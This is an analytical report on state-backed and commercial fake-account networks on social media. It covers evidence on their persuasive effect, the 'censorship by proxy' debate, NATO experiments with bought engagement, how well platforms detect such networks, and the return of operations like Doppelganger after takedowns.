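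In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. That average overstates what most respondents saw, because 1 percent of them, about 15 people, received 70 percent of the Russian posts. A tenth received 98 percent, leaving the others with roughly ten posts each over eight months. The researchers estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but most of them can have seen very few. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favored Donald Trump.

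The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a rise of 0.78 points among them would be less than 0.2 points of the national vote. An effect of that size might just have mattered in Michigan, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but Hillary Clinton also needed Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, where the margins were above 0.7.

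The study is better at excluding large effects than small ones. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and polarization, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is a loose limit, since a field experiment they cite found that targeted issue ads moved opinion by only about 0.01. They could not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, and they knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones the person read. They relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, so the exposure counts omit posts from any accounts Twitter never found. The study did not cover Facebook, where the same operators were active, or the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails.

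### Six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms

On 26 October 2022, two weeks before the US midterm elections, Twitter gave researchers data on six removed networks, three of which it had linked to Iran and three to China. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) describes what the accounts had done.

| Network and apparent origin | Accounts | Tweets | Main disguise |
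|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes (Iran) | 5 | 5,832 | Progressive advocacy group |
| EvenPolitics (Iran) | 37 | 109,410 | Liberal Americans and a news site |
| Follow Back Resistance (Iran, possibly Israel) | 16 | 24,579 | Liberal Americans |
| Florida anti-Rubio (China) | 3 | 396 | Left-leaning Floridians |
| Lead From Within (China) | 22 | 255,604 | Mostly Trump supporters |
| Pro-China (China) | 1,872 | 310,043 | Mixed, mostly on non-US subjects |

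Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes. Some of these were probably retweets, and a like on a retweet goes to the original post, so the figure may exaggerate how much people ignored the accounts. Still, DiResta and colleagues concluded that the networks got little engagement and that real Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to join.

This total was spread unevenly across the networks. The 16 accounts in the Follow Back Resistance network wrote under 4 percent of the tweets but collected 1.36 million likes, about 55 per tweet. They used hashtags under which Trump's opponents promised to follow one another, and one persona, "AliciaSmith987", gained 24,319 followers. Her most popular post, with 29,120 likes, was about Ukraine's president turning down asylum. People presumably liked it because they already agreed with it, so it is unlikely to have changed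 anyone's mind.

The 10Votes network, by contrast, had only 2,244 followers on its main Twitter account but passed as a real organization, a kind of success that likes measure poorly. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and John Fetterman, then running for the Senate, thanked it for its support. A Washington television station quoted one of its tweets, and real campaign groups listed it as a partner. A Reddit account apparently run by the same operators seems to have moderated a political forum.

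The sceptics also have to consider that policing may have kept engagement low. DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with stopping the networks before they gained significant reach. Nobody knows how large the networks would otherwise have grown, but low engagement among those a platform caught is weak evidence of how much engagement networks would get if it stopped looking for them.

### How far the fake accounts could spread a message

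A more recent paper offers the sceptics less support. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, used Twitter data to study how well placed coordinated accounts were to spread a message, but did not measure whether anyone believed it.

Researchers reconstructed who had retweeted whom among tweets about the 2019 British election. For each tweet, they counted the ordinary users who had retweeted it directly from a coordinated account, then divided by the highest count the same number of accounts could have achieved from any positions in the retweet chain. If three accounts reached four ordinary users and the best placement would have reached 40, the score is 0.1. Scores for larger chains settled at around 0.1, so the accounts achieved about a tenth of what was possible. But the researchers had selected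 these accounts for their similar behavior, and some may have been genuine activists.

The other dataset consisted of state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified and removed. For each campaign, the researchers built a retweet network that included ordinary users who had posted on the same subjects, and simulated how a message would spread through it. The fake accounts started with the message, and each account that had it got one chance to pass it to each neighbor, with a 30 percent probability of success. The researchers repeated the simulation starting from the same number of accounts in the network's most densely connected core, and again from accounts chosen at random.

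Across 16 campaigns, the fake accounts often did about as well as the core accounts. Those in the Ecuadorian campaign and most Iranian ones did better, and Cuba's also scored well. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally scored lower. The number of fake accounts did not explain the differences, which fits the researchers' view that position in the network matters more. Using other probabilities did not change the ranking of the three groups much.

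The simulation is evidence of potential reach among people who were already discussing a subject. It leaves out Twitter's ranking system, the content of posts and differences between users, all of which affect whether a real message spreads. Its result doesn't contradict Eady and colleagues, since a post can reach many people without persuading any of them. But it's a good reason not to assume that every state's accounts were as ineffective as Russia's seem to have been in 2016.

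### Harms that persuasion studies leave out

A survey of voters can't detect what happens to the people under attack, such as the journalists and opposition figures whom operators harassed in Azerbaijan and Kashmir. Operators can also flood a hashtag or comment section until real dissidents' posts are hard to find. Research on coordinated accounts commonly lists this flooding as one of their purposes, but researchers have measured it far less than voting, so the size of the harm is unclear.

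Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so giving them a reason to doubt the election result. If so, people who exaggerate the power of fake accounts help the operators by adding to that doubt.

Such exaggeration is common. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Trump, of the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and of Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika checked each claim and reported in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* that none of the communities had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

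On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. The Sunday count had moved by as much as 38 percent in recent weeks. Yet Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a chart with no named source that showed falls of 30 and then 56 percent, and the newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim. The most cited chart recorded a real collapse in automated web traffic from Yandex's network, which is mostly the company's search engine indexing pages. It did not count social media accounts.

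Graphika did find declines in Russian-speaking spaces. Its check shows that millions of people saw an unsupported claim about huge numbers of bots, but it doesn't rule out Russian accounts in the Western communities, since operators can run them from elsewhere.

Platforms can encourage the same mistake. DiResta's general point is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that attracted attention.

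### The charge of censorship by proxy

The second group of sceptics argues that the people looking for disinformation helped the US government censor its critics and other citizens. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, but these sceptics say officials got around the ban by passing names and posts to universities, charities and platforms, which removed what the government could not. Shellenberger, one of the journalists to whom Elon Musk gave access to Twitter's internal files, told a House subcommittee that agencies, contractors and platforms had "conspired to censor ordinary Americans and elected officials alike", and called this network the "Censorship Industrial Complex" (Shellenberger 2023). Mike Benz, a former State Department official, said on a podcast that the fight against disinformation "is censorship in disguise". Type Investigations' *How ideas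 of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026) quotes the remark and traces how the theory, which it regards as conspiratorial, became government policy.

In a television interview reproduced in the forum thread *The Twitter Files*, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked why the FBI was sending Twitter lists of accounts that it thought had broken Twitter's rules. He said that if this was not pressure, he did not know what was, and called it "censorship by surrogate". The majority report in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship* makes a similar case against the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. It says the agency moved from countering foreign and cyber threats to policing Americans' speech, and exceeded its authority by pressuring the platforms.

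Some of the sceptics' best material came from Twitter's own staff. Hot Air's *Twitter Files Part 17* (2023) reproduces messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi published about the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office for countering foreign propaganda. A Twitter employee named Rodericks wrote that the center had doubled its budget by "aggressively overstating threats" with accusations that neither Twitter nor outside academics could replicate. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, reviewed accounts flagged by New Knowledge, a private research firm where DiResta had worked. He thought two were commercial spam from Indonesia and another belonged to an American and was "not at all suspicious". He added that he would normally suspend the spammers but did not want to make the firm's report look correct.

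These messages show, as the critics say, that government-funded and private experts made accusations that didn't hold up and that a real American could end up on a list. But they also show that Twitter checked the lists and rejected some of the names, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that the company simply did what officials told it.

Congress terminated the GEC in December 2024. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement*, Huizenga credits the termination to his committee's investigation. Also in December, Paul (2024), the incoming chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the State Department to preserve the GEC's records for an inquiry into whether the center had violated the First Amendment.

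On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released what she said was the proof in a thread on X about the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of four research organizations, led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, that tracked rumors during the 2020 election. Rogers wrote that the partnership "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation". She argued that the GEC wanted to target domestic speech but could not do so itself, so it outsourced the work to university labs and nonprofits. Jordan's committee had argued much the same in a 104-page report in November 2023.

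### What the 15 tips contained

*The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) gives the fullest reply. DiResta helped lead the partnership and so has an obvious interest in the answer, but Jordan's committee made the records public in 2023. The GEC submitted 15 of the 639 relevant cases the partnership handled in 2020. It did not ask anyone to remove anything in any of the 15, and in 13 it named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy, such as the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik. The partnership's analysts raised nine of the 15 with platforms.

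The platforms took no visible action on 65 percent of the web addresses the partnership reported across all its cases. They labeled 21 percent, removed 13 percent and partly blocked 1 percent. Most removals involved clear violations such as phishing and fake official accounts.

Rogers relied heavily on one of the 15 tips, about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed the days after the election. The GEC analyst wrote that the possible involvement of Americans meant "I am unable to investigate the tweets or videos further", and warned that foreign proxies might amplify them. Three days later the same analyst reported that Sputnik had done so. DiResta reads the note as evidence that the analyst respected the limits of the job, while Rogers reads it as evidence of a workaround. The wording supports either reading, but an analyst who passes Americans' posts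 to a group that is allowed to investigate them has at least come close to exceeding those limits.

The reply is much stronger on scale. Rogers said the partnership had tracked nearly half a million tweets about the video calls. Researchers arrived at the figure, 475,581, after the election, when they used an archive to count how widely the story had spread. The GEC had not sent those tweets to anyone, and Twitter had not suppressed them. In *Corrections Are Censorship*, DiResta objects to the writer Jacob Siegel's similar use of a total of about 22 million tweets, which he introduced straight after describing takedown requests. As with the Yandex chart, people mistook a real number for a measure of something else.

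The critics have had little success in court so far. A federal appeals court dropped the State Department from an injunction against several agencies after finding "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged particular posts for censorship. In the summer of 2026 another court dismissed a suit against the partnership's leaders, after years of discovery had not shown that they caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts. The government settled a suit against the State Department by the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, but by then the Trump administration agreed with the plaintiffs.

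### Where the two disputes overlap

Most of the censorship argument concerns real people. The partnership was tracking election rumors, which came largely from Americans posting under their own names, including the sitting president. Platforms handle such posts under their content rules, so even if Rogers were right about the partnership, that would have little bearing on whether Facebook should have removed the Honduran president's fake supporters. The evidence on small effects concerns fake accounts, so it does not help platforms decide how to treat a real person who spreads a false story.

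Critics of the partnership don't generally defend fake foreign accounts. Rogers welcomed X's removal of the Chinese bot farm in August 2026 as a turn towards exposing propaganda. According to DiResta, a State Department contractor had advertised days earlier for an analyst to investigate coordinated influence campaigns and map bot networks.

The arguments overlap when an official tells a platform that certain accounts are foreign fakes. Such tips can be useful, as when government partners gave Twitter the lead to the Follow Back Resistance network and Twitter then found its own technical signs that the network originated in Iran and Israel. But if the tip is wrong, the official is asking the platform to remove a real person under a rule meant for impostors, and that person may never learn who made the accusation.

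Emails released by Senator Rand Paul's committee show such a request. According to McAfee (2026), in *'This occurred DURING Trump 45'*, in May 2020 State Department official Mark Lenzi listed more than a dozen accounts that he described as controlled by the Russian government, and he wanted them sent to Twitter "as disinformation accounts to be deleted". The office of the director of national intelligence forwarded the list to the FBI, and an agent in San Francisco sent it to Twitter.

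The emails show that at least one official went outside the partnership to ask for deletions. They don't contradict DiResta's count, which covers only tips sent to the partnership. One of the listed accounts, FoiaFan, was still posting in December 2026, and its owner helped circulate the emails and called them proof of censorship. Lenzi may have been wrong about that account, and Twitter either left it alone or later restored it.

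## How much fake activity the platforms miss

The total amount of fake activity is unknown, but researchers can test the platforms on a small scale by buying a known amount of fake engagement and checking later how much of it remains. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organization in Riga that NATO accredits but that does not speak for the alliance, has run this experiment six times since 2019. Its results are the best outside evidence on how much the platforms miss, but they concern engagement sellers, and state-backed networks may be easier or harder to catch.

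### How the experiment works

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and used them to publish 126 posts with no political content. They then ordered followers, likes, comments, shares and views for those posts from ten sellers, who typically offer fixed packages such as 100 likes or 1,000 views.

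The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the researchers identified 30,011 accounts behind this activity. Four weeks after the purchase, they counted how much of the engagement was still online. A week later, they checked how many of the accounts still existed. They reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, as any user can, and checked them again five days later.

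Because the researchers paid for the engagement, they know it was fake and don't have to judge whether an account belongs to a troll or an enthusiast. They checked only whether each account was still available, so they don't know why any particular one disappeared, and a seller may delete some accounts itself. They also would not have counted any action that took a platform six weeks.

### From 2019 to 2025

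In the 2019 round of its experiment, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought more than 54,000 interactions with little or no resistance. It judged that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube were all failing and that "self-regulation is not working". Bay and Fredheim, who wrote up the findings, reported that most of the fake accounts stayed active throughout the experiment.

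The platforms then removed a slightly smaller share of the accounts for several years, averaging about 20 percent in 2021, 14 percent in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2024) says the 2024 experiment took place in August and September. About a year later the average was 50.4 percent, by far the highest yet.

The table gives the 2025 account removal rates and, for three of the rounds, the share of bought engagement still online after four weeks.

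| Platform | Accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement left, 2020 | Engagement left, 2024 | Engagement left, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | – | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| X | 82% | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43.4% |
| YouTube | 55% | 97.2% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Bluesky | 55% | – | – | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Instagram | 22% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| TikTok | 4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% |

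The 50.4 percent is a plain average of the seven platforms' rates, so VKontakte, a Russian network, counts as much as Facebook. The five large Western-facing platforms (X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) average about 40 percent, which is still a big improvement on 2024. Removal of fake engagement also improved on all six platforms included in both rounds, from an average of about 11 percent in 2024 to a little under a third in 2025.

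Removing fake accounts does not always remove their likes and comments. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, but most of their likes and comments stayed, so buyers kept about 70 percent of what they had paid for. Bluesky deleted over half the accounts, though none of the engagement had gone when the researchers counted it a week earlier. TikTok removed some of the engagement but left almost all the accounts available for other customers.

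The report gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, 68.13 percent in a table and 83.13 percent in the text. The higher one fits the text's grouping of TikTok with Instagram among the weaker performers, since at 68.13 percent TikTok would have beaten VKontakte. One figure is probably a typing error, but nothing in the report shows which. According to the executive summary, X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, which roughly matches the detailed results for interactions but not the 82 percent given for accounts. The report also gives €252 as the cost of both the main purchase and a separate advertising test, which doesn't affect the removal rates but makes it hard to say what a fake like cost.

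The results also show that Meta's 99.9 percent figure is a poor guide to the fakes the company misses. In roughly the months the figure covers, Facebook left 61 percent of the experiment's accounts online for at least five weeks.

In 2025, sellers of fake activity delivered about 76.5 percent of what the researchers ordered within three days, down from about 96 percent the year before. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as a sign that platforms are blocking more. Sellers might also have learned to spread out their deliveries, which would make the fake activity harder to spot.

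In the advertising test, the researchers bought fake accounts that were ready to run ads on Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and set up their own account on X. For about €130 they got 206,234 views. They then ordered fake comments on the ads. After three days, the sellers had delivered none of the comments on TikTok, under 1 percent on Facebook, 21 percent on YouTube, 25 percent on X and more than three times the number ordered on Instagram. If TikTok and Facebook can stop nearly all bought comments under ads, a lack of technology probably doesn't explain their poor results on ordinary posts. But the sellers may have had no working method for commenting on those ads.

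### What happens to reported accounts

In every round of testing, most fake accounts stayed online after user reports. In 2019 more than 95 percent of the accounts that Bay and Fredheim reported were still online three weeks later. In 2025 Facebook removed the largest share of reported accounts within five days, at nearly a quarter, while X removed 2.5 percent and VKontakte 2 percent.

These numbers probably make X and VKontakte look worse than they are. The researchers reported accounts five weeks after the purchase, when X's systems had already removed 82 percent, so the sample could only come from the 18 percent that had got past X's automated checks. Even so, the reports identified specific accounts, and a reviewer who took them seriously ought to have confirmed more than one in 40.

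Only TikTok responded when the researchers asked the companies for comment. It said its enforcement had improved and pointed to its better removal rate in the experiment. The researchers then gave TikTok a sample of the posts they had bought engagement for. TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the others.

This is the most revealing result in the 2025 round because it shows that TikTok could recognize the fake engagement once it knew which posts to check. Sellers reuse their accounts, so these would have been a good starting point for finding others, but TikTok seems to have dealt only with the examples.

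### What a fake account costs

The prices charged for verifying fake accounts are a more indirect measure of platform defenses, but they are available for many more platforms and change daily. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let someone open an account, and sellers with large stocks of SIM cards will receive that code for customers for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In principle, a platform that rejects most suspicious sign-ups should push the price up, because sellers need more phone numbers for each account that works.

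Much of the variation in the price of verifying a fake account has causes other than the platforms' policing. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that over the year to July 2025 the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Prices differ little between the main social networks, at about 8 cents for Meta, 10 for X and 11 for TikTok.

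The researchers also tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts themselves, and succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Cheap virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms have learned to block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

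Accounts can be cheap even on a platform that removes most of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found ready-made X accounts on sale for an average of 1.3 euro cents, compared with 71.5 cents for VKontakte accounts. X removed 82 percent of the accounts in their experiment, but a seller could replace 82 accounts for about €1.07. The price of engagement may be a better guide to how much fake activity a platform removes. Of the seven platforms, X was the most expensive for a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers, and it removed the largest share of bought engagement. Bluesky was the cheapest and removed none.

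The Cambridge team tracked prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections to look for political demand. Prices rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp. Users of those apps can see the country of an account's phone number, so an operator who wants to look local needs a local number. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook and Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can pass as American. Dek also said state actors are hard to see in this market because they often use their own closed infrastructure. The index is therefore least informative about the platforms and operators that appear most often in published takedowns.

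### Operation Overload and other known campaigns

Researchers can also list the accounts or posts of a known campaign and check how many are still online. Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a pro-Russian campaign that tries to waste fact-checkers' time. Its operators make false videos and images, often with the logos of real news outlets, spread them on Telegram and X, and then ask journalists to verify them. Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024), in *Operation Overload*, collected 221 emails making such requests, which 20 organizations had received. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one, the sender asked whether CORRECTIV's work could be seen by as many people as possible.

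Atanasova and colleagues mapped 100 fake X accounts, found that the network had targeted over 800 organizations, and criticized X for leaving many of the accounts active. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) reviewed about 300 of the operation's accounts from the second quarter of that year. It found that X had removed 73 percent of the sampled posts, up from 20 percent in the previous quarter, and that TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90 percent. Most of the remaining posts attracted little or no interest from real people, though one TikTok account reached nearly 300,000 views, at least some of which may have been fake.

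CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of a report from about the same time, is harsher on X, saying it "continues to underperform", but also reports that Bluesky acted against most of the accounts. The harsher view of X may partly reflect the period covered, because CheckFirst's evidence went back to September 2024 and so included the months in which ISD found that X was removing only a fifth of the posts.

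ISD's percentages measure detection only among the accounts its analysts found by searching for typical subjects and signs of automation, not across the whole operation. The analysts could miss posts that X had deleted before the search, which would make X look worse, and well-disguised accounts that X had also overlooked, which would make it look better.

Some platforms also leave fake accounts up after others have identified them. Meta's report on the Chinese operation Spamouflage and several smaller campaigns named accounts on 16 other platforms. A week later, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research program of the German Marshall Fund, found that 11 of those platforms had removed none of them. X had removed 10 percent, Medium 40 percent, TikTok 62 percent and Reddit 95 percent. TikTok had removed a smaller share before the Guardian asked about the accounts. Most of the accounts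 had tiny audiences, so leaving them up did little immediate harm.

X was just as slow a few months later. In November 2023 Meta named 90 X accounts that belonged to Russian and Chinese networks. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* reports that X had removed only four of them by 16 February 2024, when the Washington Post wrote about the case. About 12 days later X suspended 81 more. It had had the names for three months, which supports the whistleblowers' view that publicity matters, at least at X. While following up Meta's list, the Observatory found another 21 accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network.

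Platforms did not always remove fake activity after it was publicized. In September 2024 a group of 11 organizations published an analysis of 1,366 posts on X, each from a different account, that they had linked to the Russian campaign Doppelganger. X had already suspended about half of the accounts. But Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* found that 656 of the 663 posts still online on 4 September remained up three weeks later. X had known about the report in advance, the European press had covered it widely, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to reduce the risks such campaigns pose.

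Oddly, X caught half of these accounts on its own and then almost none of the rest. Perhaps its automated systems had already removed every account they could recognize, and nobody checked the list by hand. In the NATO center's experiment, the results after accounts were reported look much the same.

Bluesky has been more active, but the operators have adapted. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in January and February 2025, they impersonated moderately well-known people who had no Bluesky account, such as political candidates and university staff. By 2026 they were taking over real accounts, mostly old and dormant ones, probably with passwords leaked from other services. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* reports that Bluesky had by then removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence activity that year,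 about double the previous year's pace. According to Digital Today's *Bluesky blocks 8526 influence accounts over 1 year targeting state linked activity*, the company says it responded within hours of the first posts and kept average views to about 50.

Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, said he had tracked a couple of hundred hacked accounts and that the real number was probably far higher. Bluesky's list is much longer than his, but neither is complete. If Linvill and Bluesky compared their lists, they could estimate how many accounts neither had found.

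### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for fake networks. Suppose that over one year a platform finds 40 networks and outside researchers, working separately, find 20, with eight networks on both lists.

The platform found eight of the outsiders' 20 networks, or 40 percent. If those 20 are typical of all the networks on the platform, then the 40 networks the platform found are also 40 percent of the total, which is therefore about 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the lengths of the two lists divided by the overlap, here 40 × 20 ÷ 8 = 100. The two lists contain 52 different networks, so both sides missed about 48.

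The estimate is rough because the lists are short. The overlap could easily have been five or eleven by chance, which would have made the estimate quite different.

| Networks on both lists | Estimated total | Share the platform found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 25% |
| 8 | 100 | 40% |
| 11 | 73 | 55% |

A bigger problem is the assumption that the two sides work separately, when in fact they share leads. Suppose the outsiders told the platform about four of the eight networks both found, and the platform would otherwise have missed those four. On its own, the platform would have found 36 networks, four of them also on the outsiders' list. The estimated total is then 36 × 20 ÷ 4 = 180. Even with the tips, the platform has found 40 of the 180, or 22 percent, which is little more than half the share originally estimated.

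Leads from the platform to the researchers also make the platform's detection rate look too high. If the outsiders learned of four of the shared networks from the platform, they found only 16 independently, and the platform also found four of those. The estimated total becomes 40 × 16 ÷ 4 = 160, and the platform's 40 networks are 25 percent of it. Leads commonly go in both directions. Facebook credited outsiders with a part in 29 of its first 78 published removals, and it regularly gave lists of accounts to DFRLab and Stanford. Comparing Meta's published cases with the researchers' reports without accounting for shared leads would therefore overstate the detection rate.

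Some networks are also harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are another 100 networks on the platform that are so well hidden that neither side could find them. The lists would still contain 40 and 20 networks with eight in common, so the formula would still give 100. But the true total would be 200, and the platform would have found only 20 percent of them.

Other errors make the platform look worse than it is. Outsiders can hardly discover a network that the platform removed on its first day, and some researchers deliberately look in countries that they think the company neglects. Both can reduce the overlap between what the platform and outsiders find, which lowers the estimated detection rate. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as one network, so anyone comparing their findings would have to match accounts rather than network names. Shared leads and well-hidden networks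 probably have a larger effect in the opposite direction, so it seems safest to treat the estimate as an upper limit.

The Doppelganger count is about the closest real example. Outsiders listed 1,366 accounts, and X had already suspended about half of them, so the same reasoning gives a detection rate of roughly 50 percent for that campaign after two or three months. The true rate was probably lower, because X had seen the report before publication and the outsiders may have spotted the accounts through the same crude patterns that X uses.

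### From engagement sellers to state-backed networks

The NATO center's results apply most directly to state-backed networks that buy from the same sellers, as some clearly do. Meta thought Spamouflage's followers had probably come from engagement farms, and CheckFirst says Operation Overload's operators use hired networks to amplify their posts on X. ISD found two groups of bots reposting the operation's content there. One group made all its reposts within one minute and the other made one a minute for hours, patterns that are among the easiest kinds of coordination to detect.

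Some of the accounts that delivered engagement to the researchers also engaged with political content. In 2025, some on X reposted attacks on the Digital Services Act and claims that China's military was superior to America's. Hundreds on Facebook followed Pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources, and some on VKontakte amplified pro-Kremlin posts. This doesn't prove that any government paid for the activity, since bots may follow popular Pages to look normal. In 2019, as many as four in five of the Facebook accounts had engaged with political content to some extent, yet Bay and Fredheim judged that over 90 percent of purchased engagement was commercial.

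Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) think that different state-backed operators probably also rented posting apps from a shared service. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* examined the apps that accounts in 43 operations had used to post on Twitter before the accounts were removed between 2018 and 2021. One group of 48 apps, each named with the word "erased" and a string of digits, appeared in campaigns linked to 12 countries. A single app appeared in campaigns from ten countries, including Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

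The shared naming pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Twitter itself may have given that label to deleted apps. The reuse of the same app by so many operations is stronger evidence, although a popular scheduling tool with many innocent customers would also produce it. Outsiders can't test the idea on newer cases because X no longer shows which app sent a post.

The results apply less well to personas that post messages, because their operators put more effort into them. X's record suggests how much that effort matters. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese-language accounts that appeared in X's Japanese-language stream between May 2024 and March 2026. It counts an account as coordinated if at least half its posts used wording that several accounts shared and at least one of them kept repeating. X had suspended 96.79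 percent of the 734,173 coordinated accounts, compared with 22 percent of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. Nearly all the coordinated content was non-political.

This is the strongest evidence in the platforms' favor, but it concerns the least careful operators. Even they made some effort to avoid filters. The most common message appeared 65.6 million times, but only 2,327 copies were identical before the researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and similar variations. The researchers caution that X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending an account, so the suspension figure doesn't measure the accuracy of their method. It also doesn't show how quickly X acted. The accounts had time to post several hundred messages each on average, but the researchers excluded accounts with fewer than 13 posts, so they would have missed any that X suspended almost immediately.

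X suspended about 97 percent of the crude spam accounts, 82 percent of the accounts that delivered bought engagement, and about half of the Doppelganger accounts before outsiders published their list. The dates and methods differ, and X may have improved since the Doppelganger count in 2024, but the order fits the idea that detection falls as operators take more care. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024. The great majority of those were probably the cruder kinds.

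Newer fake accounts may be even harder to catch. For the 2025 report, the Israeli firm Cyabra compared older spam bots with recent accounts that use AI to write comments suited to a particular conversation and place them under journalists' and influencers' posts. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the event and classed 22 percent as inauthentic. That percentage is doubtful because Cyabra sells detection services and had no independent list to check its result against. But its description of the accounts explains why a test with bought likes would not measure how well platforms catch them.

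The platforms' specialist investigators concentrate on governments, so a state-backed network may face closer scrutiny than a seller of likes. The researchers' posts came from new accounts with no real audience, where a sudden hundred likes should look suspicious. The same purchase could easily go unnoticed on a politician's popular Page, so the sellers' ordinary customers may be caught less often than the experiment implies. Nobody has measured how often platforms catch covert operations like the Iranian ones that used separate devices for each brand, and researchers can't order one to test.

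## Whether removed networks stay removed

A takedown removes accounts, but the operators keep their staff, budget and instructions and can open new accounts the next day. Zhang said the networks in Honduras and Azerbaijan came back this way. Meta accepts the general point, writing in its August 2026 report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

Nobody knows how often removed networks return, because a platform can miss a well-disguised return or mistake it for a new network. Two operations, Doppelganger from Russia and Spamouflage from China, have returned so often and so recognizably that outsiders can follow them over several years. They are extreme cases, and some of the hundreds of other networks that Meta has removed may never have come back.

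### Doppelganger

Meta first removed Doppelganger in September 2022. According to an article on TechYes, its operators had built copies of the websites of Der Spiegel, the Guardian and Bild, and used social media accounts to share invented articles from them. Most of the articles attacked Ukraine and its refugees or argued against sanctions on Russia. Meta called it the largest and most complex Russian operation it had disrupted since the war in Ukraine began, and attributed it to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Justice Department has since linked the early infrastructure to ANO Dialog and the firm Structura National Technology as well.

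A platform can easily block a cloned site once it knows the address, so the operators had reason to hide theirs. In 2023 and 2024 Meta saw them using redirects and geographic filtering. An ad would link to an address with no obvious connection to the campaign, which would redirect visitors to the real site. Geographic filtering let the operators redirect only visitors with, for example, German IP addresses, so a reviewer in California who clicked the same ad would see something harmless.

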